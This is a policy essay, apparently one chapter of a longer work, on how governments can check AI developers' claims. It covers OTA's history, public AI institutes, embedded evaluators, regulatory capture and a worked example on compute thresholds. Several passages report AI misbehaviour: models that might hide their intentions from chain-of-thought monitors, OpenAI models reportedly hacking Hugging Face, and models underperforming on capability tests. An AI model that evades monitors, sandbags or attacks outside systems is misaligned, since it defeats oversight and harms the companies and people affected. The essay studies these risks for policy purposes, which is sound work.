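A government needs its own experts to check a developer's claims, but many of the best-qualified people work for developers. The US Congress faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when members voting on supersonic airliners and missile defenses got most of their technical advice from the president's officials or from companies that wanted the contracts.

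### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked only for Congress. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, with equal numbers from each party. Committee chairs requested most of the studies, and the board decided which ones to start. Companies could therefore suggest questions but not commission studies.

For each study, OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel from industry, universities, unions and campaign groups. Panel members argued over the plan and later over the draft, but the staff wrote the report and added a notice that the panel did not necessarily "approve, disapprove, or endorse" it. Outside reviewers then commented, and the board voted on whether to release the report. OTA usually compared options without recommending one. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, argues in *The Politics of Expertise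 in Congress* (1996) that OTA stayed neutral partly to survive, because it had to keep both parties and many committees satisfied.

OTA's neutrality didn't prevent every dispute. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for OTA on President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles. He judged the chance of a near-perfect shield too remote to base policy on. The Defense Department wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had other experts review it and then stood by it.

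Independence from industry did not protect Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from politicians. By the early 1990s OTA had about 200 staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, promising to cut Congress's own spending, and closed OTA in September 1995. Critics said that it duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies, which could take two years, often came too late for the vote. Some Republicans also still resented its work on missile defense.

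OTA's method would suit many questions in a national AI strategy, such as how data centers will affect electricity prices. A two-year study would be too slow for others, since OpenAI went from offering voluntary access to supporting compulsory rules in about eighteen months. The 1972 law also barred OTA from running laboratories, so it couldn't have tested an AI model itself.

### Three public bodies that examine models

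Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a body that can provide expertise that does not depend on developers. The figures in the table come from different years and cover different jobs, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million (2024) | About €46.5 million at its start (2024) |
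| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | A small team inside a federal standards agency | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff (2025) |
| How it gets access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement or legal demand |
| Can it keep a model off the market? | No | No | Yes, through the European Commission |

The British institute has about eight times the money Congress allowed the American center, although most of the leading developers are American. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but fewer than 125 of its staff examine frontier models, because others promote the use of AI in Europe or work on other parts of the law.

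OpenAI says its agreements with the British and American bodies are voluntary. In June 2026 it said it would let the US government review its models before release under an executive order from President Trump that is also voluntary (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Many details of the government's process with AI companies are confidential, according to Tucker (2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). Officials in other countries and most members of Congress therefore can't use the reviews to check what a developer says in a roadmap.

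The British institute publishes more, including free software that lets anyone test models in closed environments called sandboxes. Its researchers also contribute to public work on monitoring. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other software to scan that text for signs of deception or sabotage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group that included researchers from the institute and several developers, warns that this safeguard is fragile because models might come to solve hard problems without visible reasoning or learn to hide their intentions from a monitor.

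A strategy that relied on developers to monitor their models' reasoning would need to account for this. Developers also study the problem, but each has a commercial reason to present its own monitoring as adequate. The institute doesn't have that incentive because it doesn't sell a model. It still needs developers' cooperation for some of its work, because companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

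### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some dangers. A model can cause harm inside the company before testers receive it, and much of the risk depends on how well the company supervises it there. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. A government institute that sees only finished models couldn't have caught it either.

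In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon did the same. Earlier terms were much tighter. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it reviews and approves what outside testers publish. Its sample contract treats its own terms and results from unreleased models as confidential.

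Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now work in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI agreed to pilots with four organizations in November 2026. The table covers the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
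| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can remove from a report | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions | What OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions |

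Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible if a report describes a security hole that criminals could use. Delaying a finding that a company's safety tests are weak is harder to justify, especially if officials are about to finish a strategy that relies on those tests.

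Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to its own agreement. Apollo's evaluators can't publish something an OpenAI employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can disclose the refusal.

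The other two pilots are quite different, going by the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards), and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's pilot looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a government shouldn't count it as outside oversight.

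### What the evaluators have been able to tell the public

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic more than once. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view partly on other evidence, including its own tests.

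METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers a later report. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models Anthropic had in July had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outside judgment like this is useful to a government because a developer has an interest in deciding that its models haven't crossed a threshold.

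However, readers can't check most of the reasons. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, and METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But officials who rely on the report have to trust METR's judgment unless the government has its own staff who can see the full version.

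EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo considered its access to OpenAI too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". The pilot could therefore end without showing whether OpenAI's models would secretly act against users. Transluce also says its access isn't "employee-like".

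Evaluators can appeal within OpenAI. Transluce, for example, can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the committee will receive an unredacted report. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign site. Zico Kolter, who has chaired the committee, is one of the two who don't, so the appeal has some value even though it stays within OpenAI. A law could require evaluators to give the unredacted report to a public body as well, under the same duty of secrecy.

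### Access by agreement and access by law

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. By contrast, federal law lets an examiner look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. OpenAI's pilots have fixed lengths, and OpenAI will have a say in whether they continue. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

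The EU's powers over AI developers are the closest to a bank examiner's. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also provides for a panel of scientists, independent of AI companies, who can alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model.

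These powers may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. Embedded evaluators are most useful for such models.

Voluntary access also has advantages. A company can arrange it in weeks, while a law takes years, and its engineers may speak more freely to people who can't fine their employer. Legal powers do little for an agency that doesn't know what to look for, as the FAA's experience with Boeing's flight software showed.

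A developer is most likely to withdraw voluntary access during a serious dispute, which is when a government needs it. A government could use voluntary pilots to train its staff while it prepares a law requiring access. OpenAI may not object, since it endorsed a bill in September 2026 that would require outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

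### Staff and money

Evaluators and developers often come from the same small community. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is reasonable, but audit firms can recruit from a much larger profession. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at a developer might exclude most people who know how to test a frontier model.

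People also move between governments and developers. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, later led AI safety at the US government's testing institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the US Army, to advise on national security. Neither move is improper, and Christiano has long warned about the dangers of AI. But an official who might want such a job later has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Governments can reduce this problem with waiting periods before officials can join developers and with salaries high enough to keep them.

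Developers also fund possible critics. Semafor reported that OpenAI was giving 14 policy projects a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. The recipients included the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the center-left Progressive Policy Institute. An organization that hopes for another grant has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI. Still, OpenAI may gain nothing from any particular study, and think tanks of different politics are unlikely to simply repeat its views. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and policy work.

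Industry can fund the government's expertise if companies can't attach conditions to the money. National banks, for example, pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees. But compulsory fees may not keep a regulator independent if companies can choose which regulator they pay. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a federal agency that depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for being lenient. A levy on AI developers should therefore go to a body they can't choose or leave.

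### OpenAI's offer to train the overseers

In August 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million to help oversight bodies in democracies develop the expertise and tools they need to examine how their governments use AI for national security (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*). The money would pay for training, technical support and credits for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also plans to test software that would help reviewers examine decisions officials made with AI. Reviewers could see the AI system's inputs and outputs, and which other tools it used. OpenAI expects the software to work with other companies' models where possible, and will ask civil society groups for advice, according to 商傳媒's *運用 AI 監督 AI OpenAI 投入 500 萬美元助攻政府國安監管* (2026).

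Governments need expertise that does not depend on developers. Few staff of a parliamentary intelligence committee could work out how a language model had affected a decision about a surveillance target. OpenAI knows what its systems record, but it states in its national security principles that it is "not a government oversight body".

But OpenAI works with the US Department of War and has partnerships on cyber defense with several other governments. Some reviewers would therefore be using OpenAI's training and software to examine decisions that officials made with OpenAI's products. They might get very good at spotting when an official misused a model, but never learn to ask whether the model was reliable enough for the job. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it, because people who write a course about their own product naturally start with how it is supposed to work.

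An oversight body can judge OpenAI's offer of training, software and credits by asking whether it could still do its work if OpenAI withdrew the next day. Its staff would keep what they had learned about how language models work, but they would struggle to read records if their only tool for doing so ran on donated credits. The body could reasonably accept the training if universities or rival companies taught part of the course, and use the software if independent engineers could inspect it. It should pay for its own model use.

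Governments don't need OpenAI's $5 million. If 20 oversight bodies shared it equally, each would get $250,000, perhaps enough to employ one experienced engineer for a year. The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about $250,000 a day. OpenAI's knowledge is more valuable than the money, and a government could ask for it without accepting the funding.

### Paying someone to argue the other side

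An American power company that wants to raise its prices has to persuade a state commission. If the increase would cost a million households $50 a year each, the company would gain $50 million a year and could afford excellent lawyers and economists, but no household would hire an expert to save $50. Most states therefore have a consumer advocate, a public office that argues for households before the commission. It can hire its own experts, demand data from the company and appeal the commission's decisions. Utilities often fund the office through a charge, which they usually pass on to customers.

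State consumer advocates put into practice the idea that opposed advisers can reveal more than one adviser alone, and some evidence suggests that they work. In a study of Florida covering 1976 to 2002, Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found that settlements negotiated by the state's advocate accounted for most of the reductions in electricity rates. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) compared states in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* and linked advocates to decisions more favorable to consumers. But states may have created advocates because their politicians already wanted lower prices, which makes it hard to isolate the advocates' own effect.

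An advocate for people affected by AI would have a harder job than an advocate for electricity customers, who mostly want the same thing, a reliable supply at a low price. People affected by AI include authors, job seekers, electricity customers and anyone a dangerous model might hurt, and their interests can conflict. A government might need separate advocates for a few groups that have no well-funded association of their own.

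The advocate would also need access to documents beyond the published roadmap, or it would be little better off than any other reader. Utility advocates can demand documents because a price review is a formal legal proceeding. Making a national AI strategy usually isn't, so the government itself would have to give the advocate access to developers' evidence.

### Critics inside government

*Regulatory Contrarians* (2011), by the American law professors Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz, describes a broader category than advocates, who argue for a particular group. A regulatory contrarian is an official body, linked to a regulator but independent of it, that studies the regulator's work and criticizes it in public. It can't make rules or overrule anyone, so it depends on persuasion. McDonnell and Schwarcz wrote after the 2008 financial crisis and wanted someone inside the system whose job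 was to question the assumptions that regulators and the industry shared.

The US National Taxpayer Advocate shows how a government can protect an internal critic. The office belongs to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, but its head sends reports directly to Congress, and neither the IRS nor the Treasury may review them first. The IRS must respond formally to the advocate's recommendations within three months. The advocate cannot have worked for the IRS in the two years before taking the job, except in that office, and must agree not to work for the IRS for five years after leaving. A government could give an AI critic the same protections, with a similar ban on jobs at developers.

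The evidence on such critics is mostly case studies. Congress included several of the Taxpayer Advocate's proposals in a 2019 law on the IRS, though it might have adopted some of them anyway. Schwarcz studied programs that bring consumer representatives into insurance regulation and concluded that they can limit industry's influence under the right conditions. Nobody has shown that a critic would have stopped a particular case of capture. A government can also ignore a critic, or cut the budget of one it dislikes, as Congress did with OTA.

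### What a small country can afford

A country of two million people can't match the British institute. Even if it found the money, it might struggle to hire 100 specialists. Developers may also see little reason to give a small market early access to their models. Officials there could reasonably conclude that developers are their only source of expertise.

European countries avoided that choice with medicines. A company that wants to sell a new drug across the EU can apply once to the European Medicines Agency. Experts from two national regulators lead the assessment, other countries' experts comment, and the approval applies in every member country. A small country like Malta gets a far more thorough review than it could carry out alone.

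Similar cooperation on AI has begun. In November 2024, ten governments and regional bodies, including Kenya and Singapore, launched a network of AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests. About 30 countries nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives every government the same summary of the science. Independent evaluators also publish work that any country can use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines AI agents working inside four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies controlled which non-public details METR could release, but METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

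Most shared expertise comes from a few large countries, which can change their policies. The United States, for example, renamed its AI safety institute in 2025 and gave it different priorities. An agreement with a developer may also prevent a government from sharing results with other governments. A small country can't learn from shared tests whether its grid can support a data center or how much a change in copyright law would cost its authors. To answer those questions, it needs a few officials of its own, a local university and enough money to commission a second opinion.

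## How should a government handle a roadmap it receives?

A government with its own experts still has to decide what part developers should play in making its AI strategy. Some people would shut developers out, and others would let them help write it.

### Four views of the developer's role

The strictest view is that governments should treat AI developers the way the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty treats cigarette companies, whose drafts officials are meant to refuse. Among AI researchers, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They list 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, draw parallels with the tobacco, drug and oil industries, and want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. One of their examples is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped to draft and which they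 report got weaker at each stage, until its protections for human rights were optional. If officials can't tell which of a company's hundred suggested edits matters, they may be safer accepting none.

Another view is that a government should treat a roadmap as one submission among many. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it invited anyone to comment through the same online form and said it might publish every response with the sender's name. Companies get no special access this way, and their critics can see what they wrote. But the department told people not to send confidential information, so a developer couldn't use the form to report what only it knows.

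Some officials treat developers as partners in drafting. Anthropic says the congressional offices that received its draft bill had asked for legislative text. A more cautious form of partnership is "trust but verify", an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out and SB 53 largely follows. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this as a way to learn about a technology that changes quickly. Detailed rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The approach gives companies a large role in choosing safety practices, but a legislature can accept it and still write the law itself.

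The remaining view is that a government should settle its own aims and options before consulting developers. California moved in this direction in November 2026. Its Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials who have already written down what they want can see where a roadmap differs from it, but they risk committing themselves before learning something important.

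A government can combine these views by treating a developer differently at different stages. It can write its own aims without the developer, require the developer to supply facts, hear the developer's opinions in public, and refuse developer-written text on certain subjects.

### Is AI like tobacco?

AI developers share more goals with governments than tobacco companies do. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so health ministries want people to smoke less, and a tobacco company loses sales when that policy works. Most governments want people to use AI more, and on several safety problems they want the same thing as developers. No developer wants criminals to steal its best model, or wants its own AI agents to break into a customer's systems. Developers also have a reason to prevent disasters, which could lead to much harsher rules for the whole industry.

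A developer bears the full cost of a delay but only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost its developer $300 million and prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in harm. The delay is worth $1 billion to the public on average. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so removing the risk is worth at most $100 million to it, and even an honest company could decide to release the model. The conflict between its interests and the public's is therefore greatest over rare, very large harms, which are the main subject of frontier safety rules.

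A government would also lose more information by shutting out AI developers than by shutting out tobacco companies. Scientists didn't need tobacco companies' help to show that smoking causes cancer, because they could follow smokers and nonsmokers themselves, but outsiders can't study an unreleased AI model without its developer's help. Some of the most useful recent data came from companies that chose to publish it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that releasing the company's training measurements gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. A company would have less reason to accept that disadvantage if the government refused to listen to it.

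Even the tobacco treaty calls on governments to make companies disclose what is in their products. A government could take the same approach to AI, requiring developers to disclose information while refusing their policy advice. Few governments yet have the legal powers to require such disclosure, and those without them would lose the most by excluding developers.

The comparison with tobacco therefore supports keeping developers out of particular decisions, but not ignoring them. A government would be wrong to refuse a developer's evidence about how its model escaped a test environment, but also wrong to let the same developer define which escapes must be reported.

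### A procedure for reading a roadmap

The steps below combine parts of all four views. They are a synthesis of the arguments and cases above, not a tested protocol.

1. Before opening the roadmap, write down the government's aims, the options it already knows about and the facts that would change its mind. Date the note. Officials can revise it later, but they should record what persuaded them.
2. Record who wrote the roadmap, who paid for it and for the research it cites, and what each of them sells.
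3. Separate its factual claims, forecasts, value judgments and requests.
4. Verify the facts that matter to the decision, using people the author didn't choose.
5. Find the best-informed person who disagrees and pay for that person's time if necessary.
6. Compare each request with options the author left out, including those in the government's own note.
7. Publish the decision with reasons, and say which parts came from the roadmap.

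The second step should cover think tanks as well as companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Carnegie lists both moves in the report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) report on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point. AEI is among the think tanks that have received OpenAI policy grants. An official who reads both reports and OpenAI's roadmap shouldn't count them as three unconnected opinions, although none of this shows that either report is wrong or that a developer paid for it.

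Forecasts need different treatment from facts because nobody can verify them yet. Officials can ask for each forecast's range, its assumptions and an early sign that would show it is failing. Elected politicians should make the value judgments, such as how much delay is acceptable to avoid a small chance of disaster, because no expert can settle them.

Running every request through all seven steps would take too long. If a team needed five working days per request, it would take 200 days to check all 40 suggestions in OpenAI's Australian blueprint, but only 25 to check the five that mattered most. Requests that affect the government's power over developers should come first.

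### Decisions to keep at a distance

On five subjects, the developer's stake is so large that government lawyers should write the first draft. The developer should see the draft only when everyone else does, but can still supply facts that help officials get it right.

| Decision | The developer's stake | What to ask the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm triggers intervention | A higher threshold means fewer interventions | Test results and records of incidents and near misses |
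| Standards for independent evaluators | A lenient evaluator is cheaper and less likely to embarrass it | How long a thorough test takes and what access it needs |
| Power to stop a model | A mistaken order costs it sales, while others bear much of the cost of a late one | How to shut the model down and which services would fail |
| Liability | It may have to pay for the damage | Past claims and the terms its insurers offer |
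| Preemption | A weak national law could replace stricter state ones | The measured cost of complying with different state laws |

A government can keep a roadmap's author at a distance without assuming that the author is wrong. Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed that complying with federal safety rules should give a company no immunity from lawsuits and no presumption in its favor. That would leave Anthropic exposed to lawsuits that a safe harbor would block. A government might well reach the same position, but it should first hear from insurers and from people who bring such lawsuits.

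### An example: the compute threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models whose training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's framework would use a threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth as many, but would cover only developers that also meet a revenue or spending test. Suppose officials in a country with no frontier AI law have to choose between these two thresholds.

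The government's note of aims might say that the law should cover any model that could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack or large-scale hacking, while sparing university laboratories. Lawmakers use training compute as a rough sign of danger, partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but compute is not itself part of the aim.

Next, officials record the author's interest. Anthropic supported SB 53 with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, and co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company saw that figure as a starting point. He also says a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. His remarks come from *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on his posts of December 4.

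The proposal might burden some competitors more than Anthropic, even though it appears to work against Anthropic's own interests. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a single model above the compute threshold. If any Claude model has passed the current threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic is already covered, and a lower threshold would only bring in more of its models. A rival whose models all fall between the two thresholds would become a frontier developer for the first time. Officials would need every company's training compute figures to know which companies the change would affect most.

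The third step is to sort what Anthropic has said.

| Statement | Kind | What officials should do |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations | Fact | Inspect the training records |
| Progress may speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much | Forecast | Ask what evidence would show that it's wrong |
| It is reasonable for the law to cover more Claude models | Value judgment | Leave it to ministers |
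| The line should be 10²⁵ | Request | Compare it with other triggers |

### What officials could not have known

The first statement in the table comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. He wrote that some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

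An outsider could easily overestimate training compute, which is roughly the number of chips, times each chip's top speed, times the share of that speed it achieves in practice, times the number of seconds. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed. The total is about 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who guessed twice as many chips and twice as many days would get four times the true figure. The same error would put a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations at 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold even though the true figure is below it.

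Officials could not have corrected such an error on their own, because the leading developers generally keep these figures secret. But officials could have known the estimates were unreliable. In March 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that its Sonnet 3.7 model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) published the correction on his blog.

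Kaplan's statement is still a company's claim about itself. A government with inspection powers could compare the training logs with data center records. A government without those powers could ask an evaluator working inside Anthropic to confirm only that most of the models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, without publishing any model's figure.

Officials should also check McCandlish's claim about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. According to IT之家, he said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that SB 53 didn't cover the hack. But McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so officials should ask OpenAI how much compute it used to train the models.

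Even a lower compute threshold might not have made the Hugging Face hack reportable. Under Anthropic's own framework, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. There are other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but a hack that injured nobody might meet none of them. Officials who lowered the threshold in response to the hack could find that they needed to change the definition of a reportable incident.

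### What counts as training

Two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different models if they count compute from different stages of development. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with further examples (fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning. They may also use compute to run another model that produces some of the training data.

| Rule | Line | Compute that counts |
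|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | All training compute added together; the act's preamble includes generating synthetic data |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | "Training FLOP", with no further definition |

Suppose pretraining takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, reinforcement learning takes 3 × 10²⁵ and generating data takes 4 × 10²⁵. California counts the first two, which total 9 × 10²⁵, just under its threshold. The EU also counts data generation, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10²⁶. A developer near a threshold could move work from one stage to another to stay below it.

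The definition also affects how to read Anthropic's statement. backslashN (2026) reports in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. If so, Anthropic's way of counting is close to California's. Officials should still ask whether the figures include the compute Anthropic used to generate data.

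The EU's threshold also works differently. A model above 10²⁵ is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A country that copied only the number would leave out both the chance to rebut and the power to designate.

### Finding someone who disagrees

Officials considering a compute threshold need to hear from two kinds of critic. A university laboratory or a smaller company might argue that a threshold of 10²⁵ will soon cover harmless models. Someone who studies AI progress might argue that any compute threshold is becoming outdated. Extending the second concern, backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters.

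The response to a related OpenAI proposal shows how useful outside critics can be. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, concluded that a simple version of the limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development. They pointed out that a company could cheat. It could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and because that model would predict ordinary text badly, it could stay within the limit. Pachocki's own list of four weaknesses, which included the difficulty of comparing companies, didn't mention this one.

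In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluators Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined data OpenAI had released on 13 models. They found that pretraining loss had been improving about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. Another company couldn't repeat the test exactly, because OpenAI had used text from its own codebase. No outsider could have done this analysis if OpenAI had kept the data private, and OpenAI's account alone would have left out some objections.

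### Other triggers to compare

SB 53 gives the Department of Technology several tests for a good definition. Two of them are that a developer should be able to tell early whether the law covers it, and that outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The entries in the table are judgments about how well five possible triggers meet those two tests and how each could fail.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | How it could miss a dangerous model |
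|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Only with the developer's records | Better methods get more from fewer operations |
| Revenue or research spending | Mostly | Yes, from audited accounts | A small company trains it |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly | Only with the raw model and an agreed test text | It gains the ability later, through reinforcement learning |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No | Yes, with access to the model | The tests are out of date, or the model underperforms on them |
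| Designation by a regulator | No | Yes, if the regulator publishes its decisions | The regulator doesn't know about it |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of the problem with pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A law that used loss alone would have treated the two models the same and encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

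Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later but doesn't propose letting a regulator name an individual model that falls below the line.

An earlier version of SB 53 included a related power, which would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), written for a California Assembly committee, lawmakers removed that power "to address opposition concerns" and replaced it with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic's framework uses the same $500 million threshold. A country that copied it would be adopting the result of a political compromise in California, probably without knowing it.

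The replacement for the attorney general's power is slow. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027, but it considered only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026. Anthropic published its figures six months after that deadline, too late for the consultation, though the law doesn't bar the department from using them.

### Making the decision

If officials had to choose between the two thresholds, 10²⁵ would be the better-supported choice. Based on Anthropic's figures, a 10²⁶ threshold would probably miss some of the most capable models, and the revenue and spending tests would exempt most universities and small companies.

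But the lower threshold would also become outdated. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below 10²⁵ soon afterward. The power to lower the threshold therefore matters more than the starting number. A sensible law could use 10²⁵ to decide who has to report to the regulator, use tests for dangerous abilities to decide who has heavier duties, and let the regulator add models that these criteria miss.

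When the government publishes its reasons, it should state that the threshold came from Anthropic, whether anyone had verified Anthropic's figures, and why officials rejected the other triggers. It should also state what evidence would make it reconsider the threshold, such as a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that lose from the decision can then challenge the reasoning, and the next government won't have to guess why the threshold was chosen.

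### Software that compares proposals

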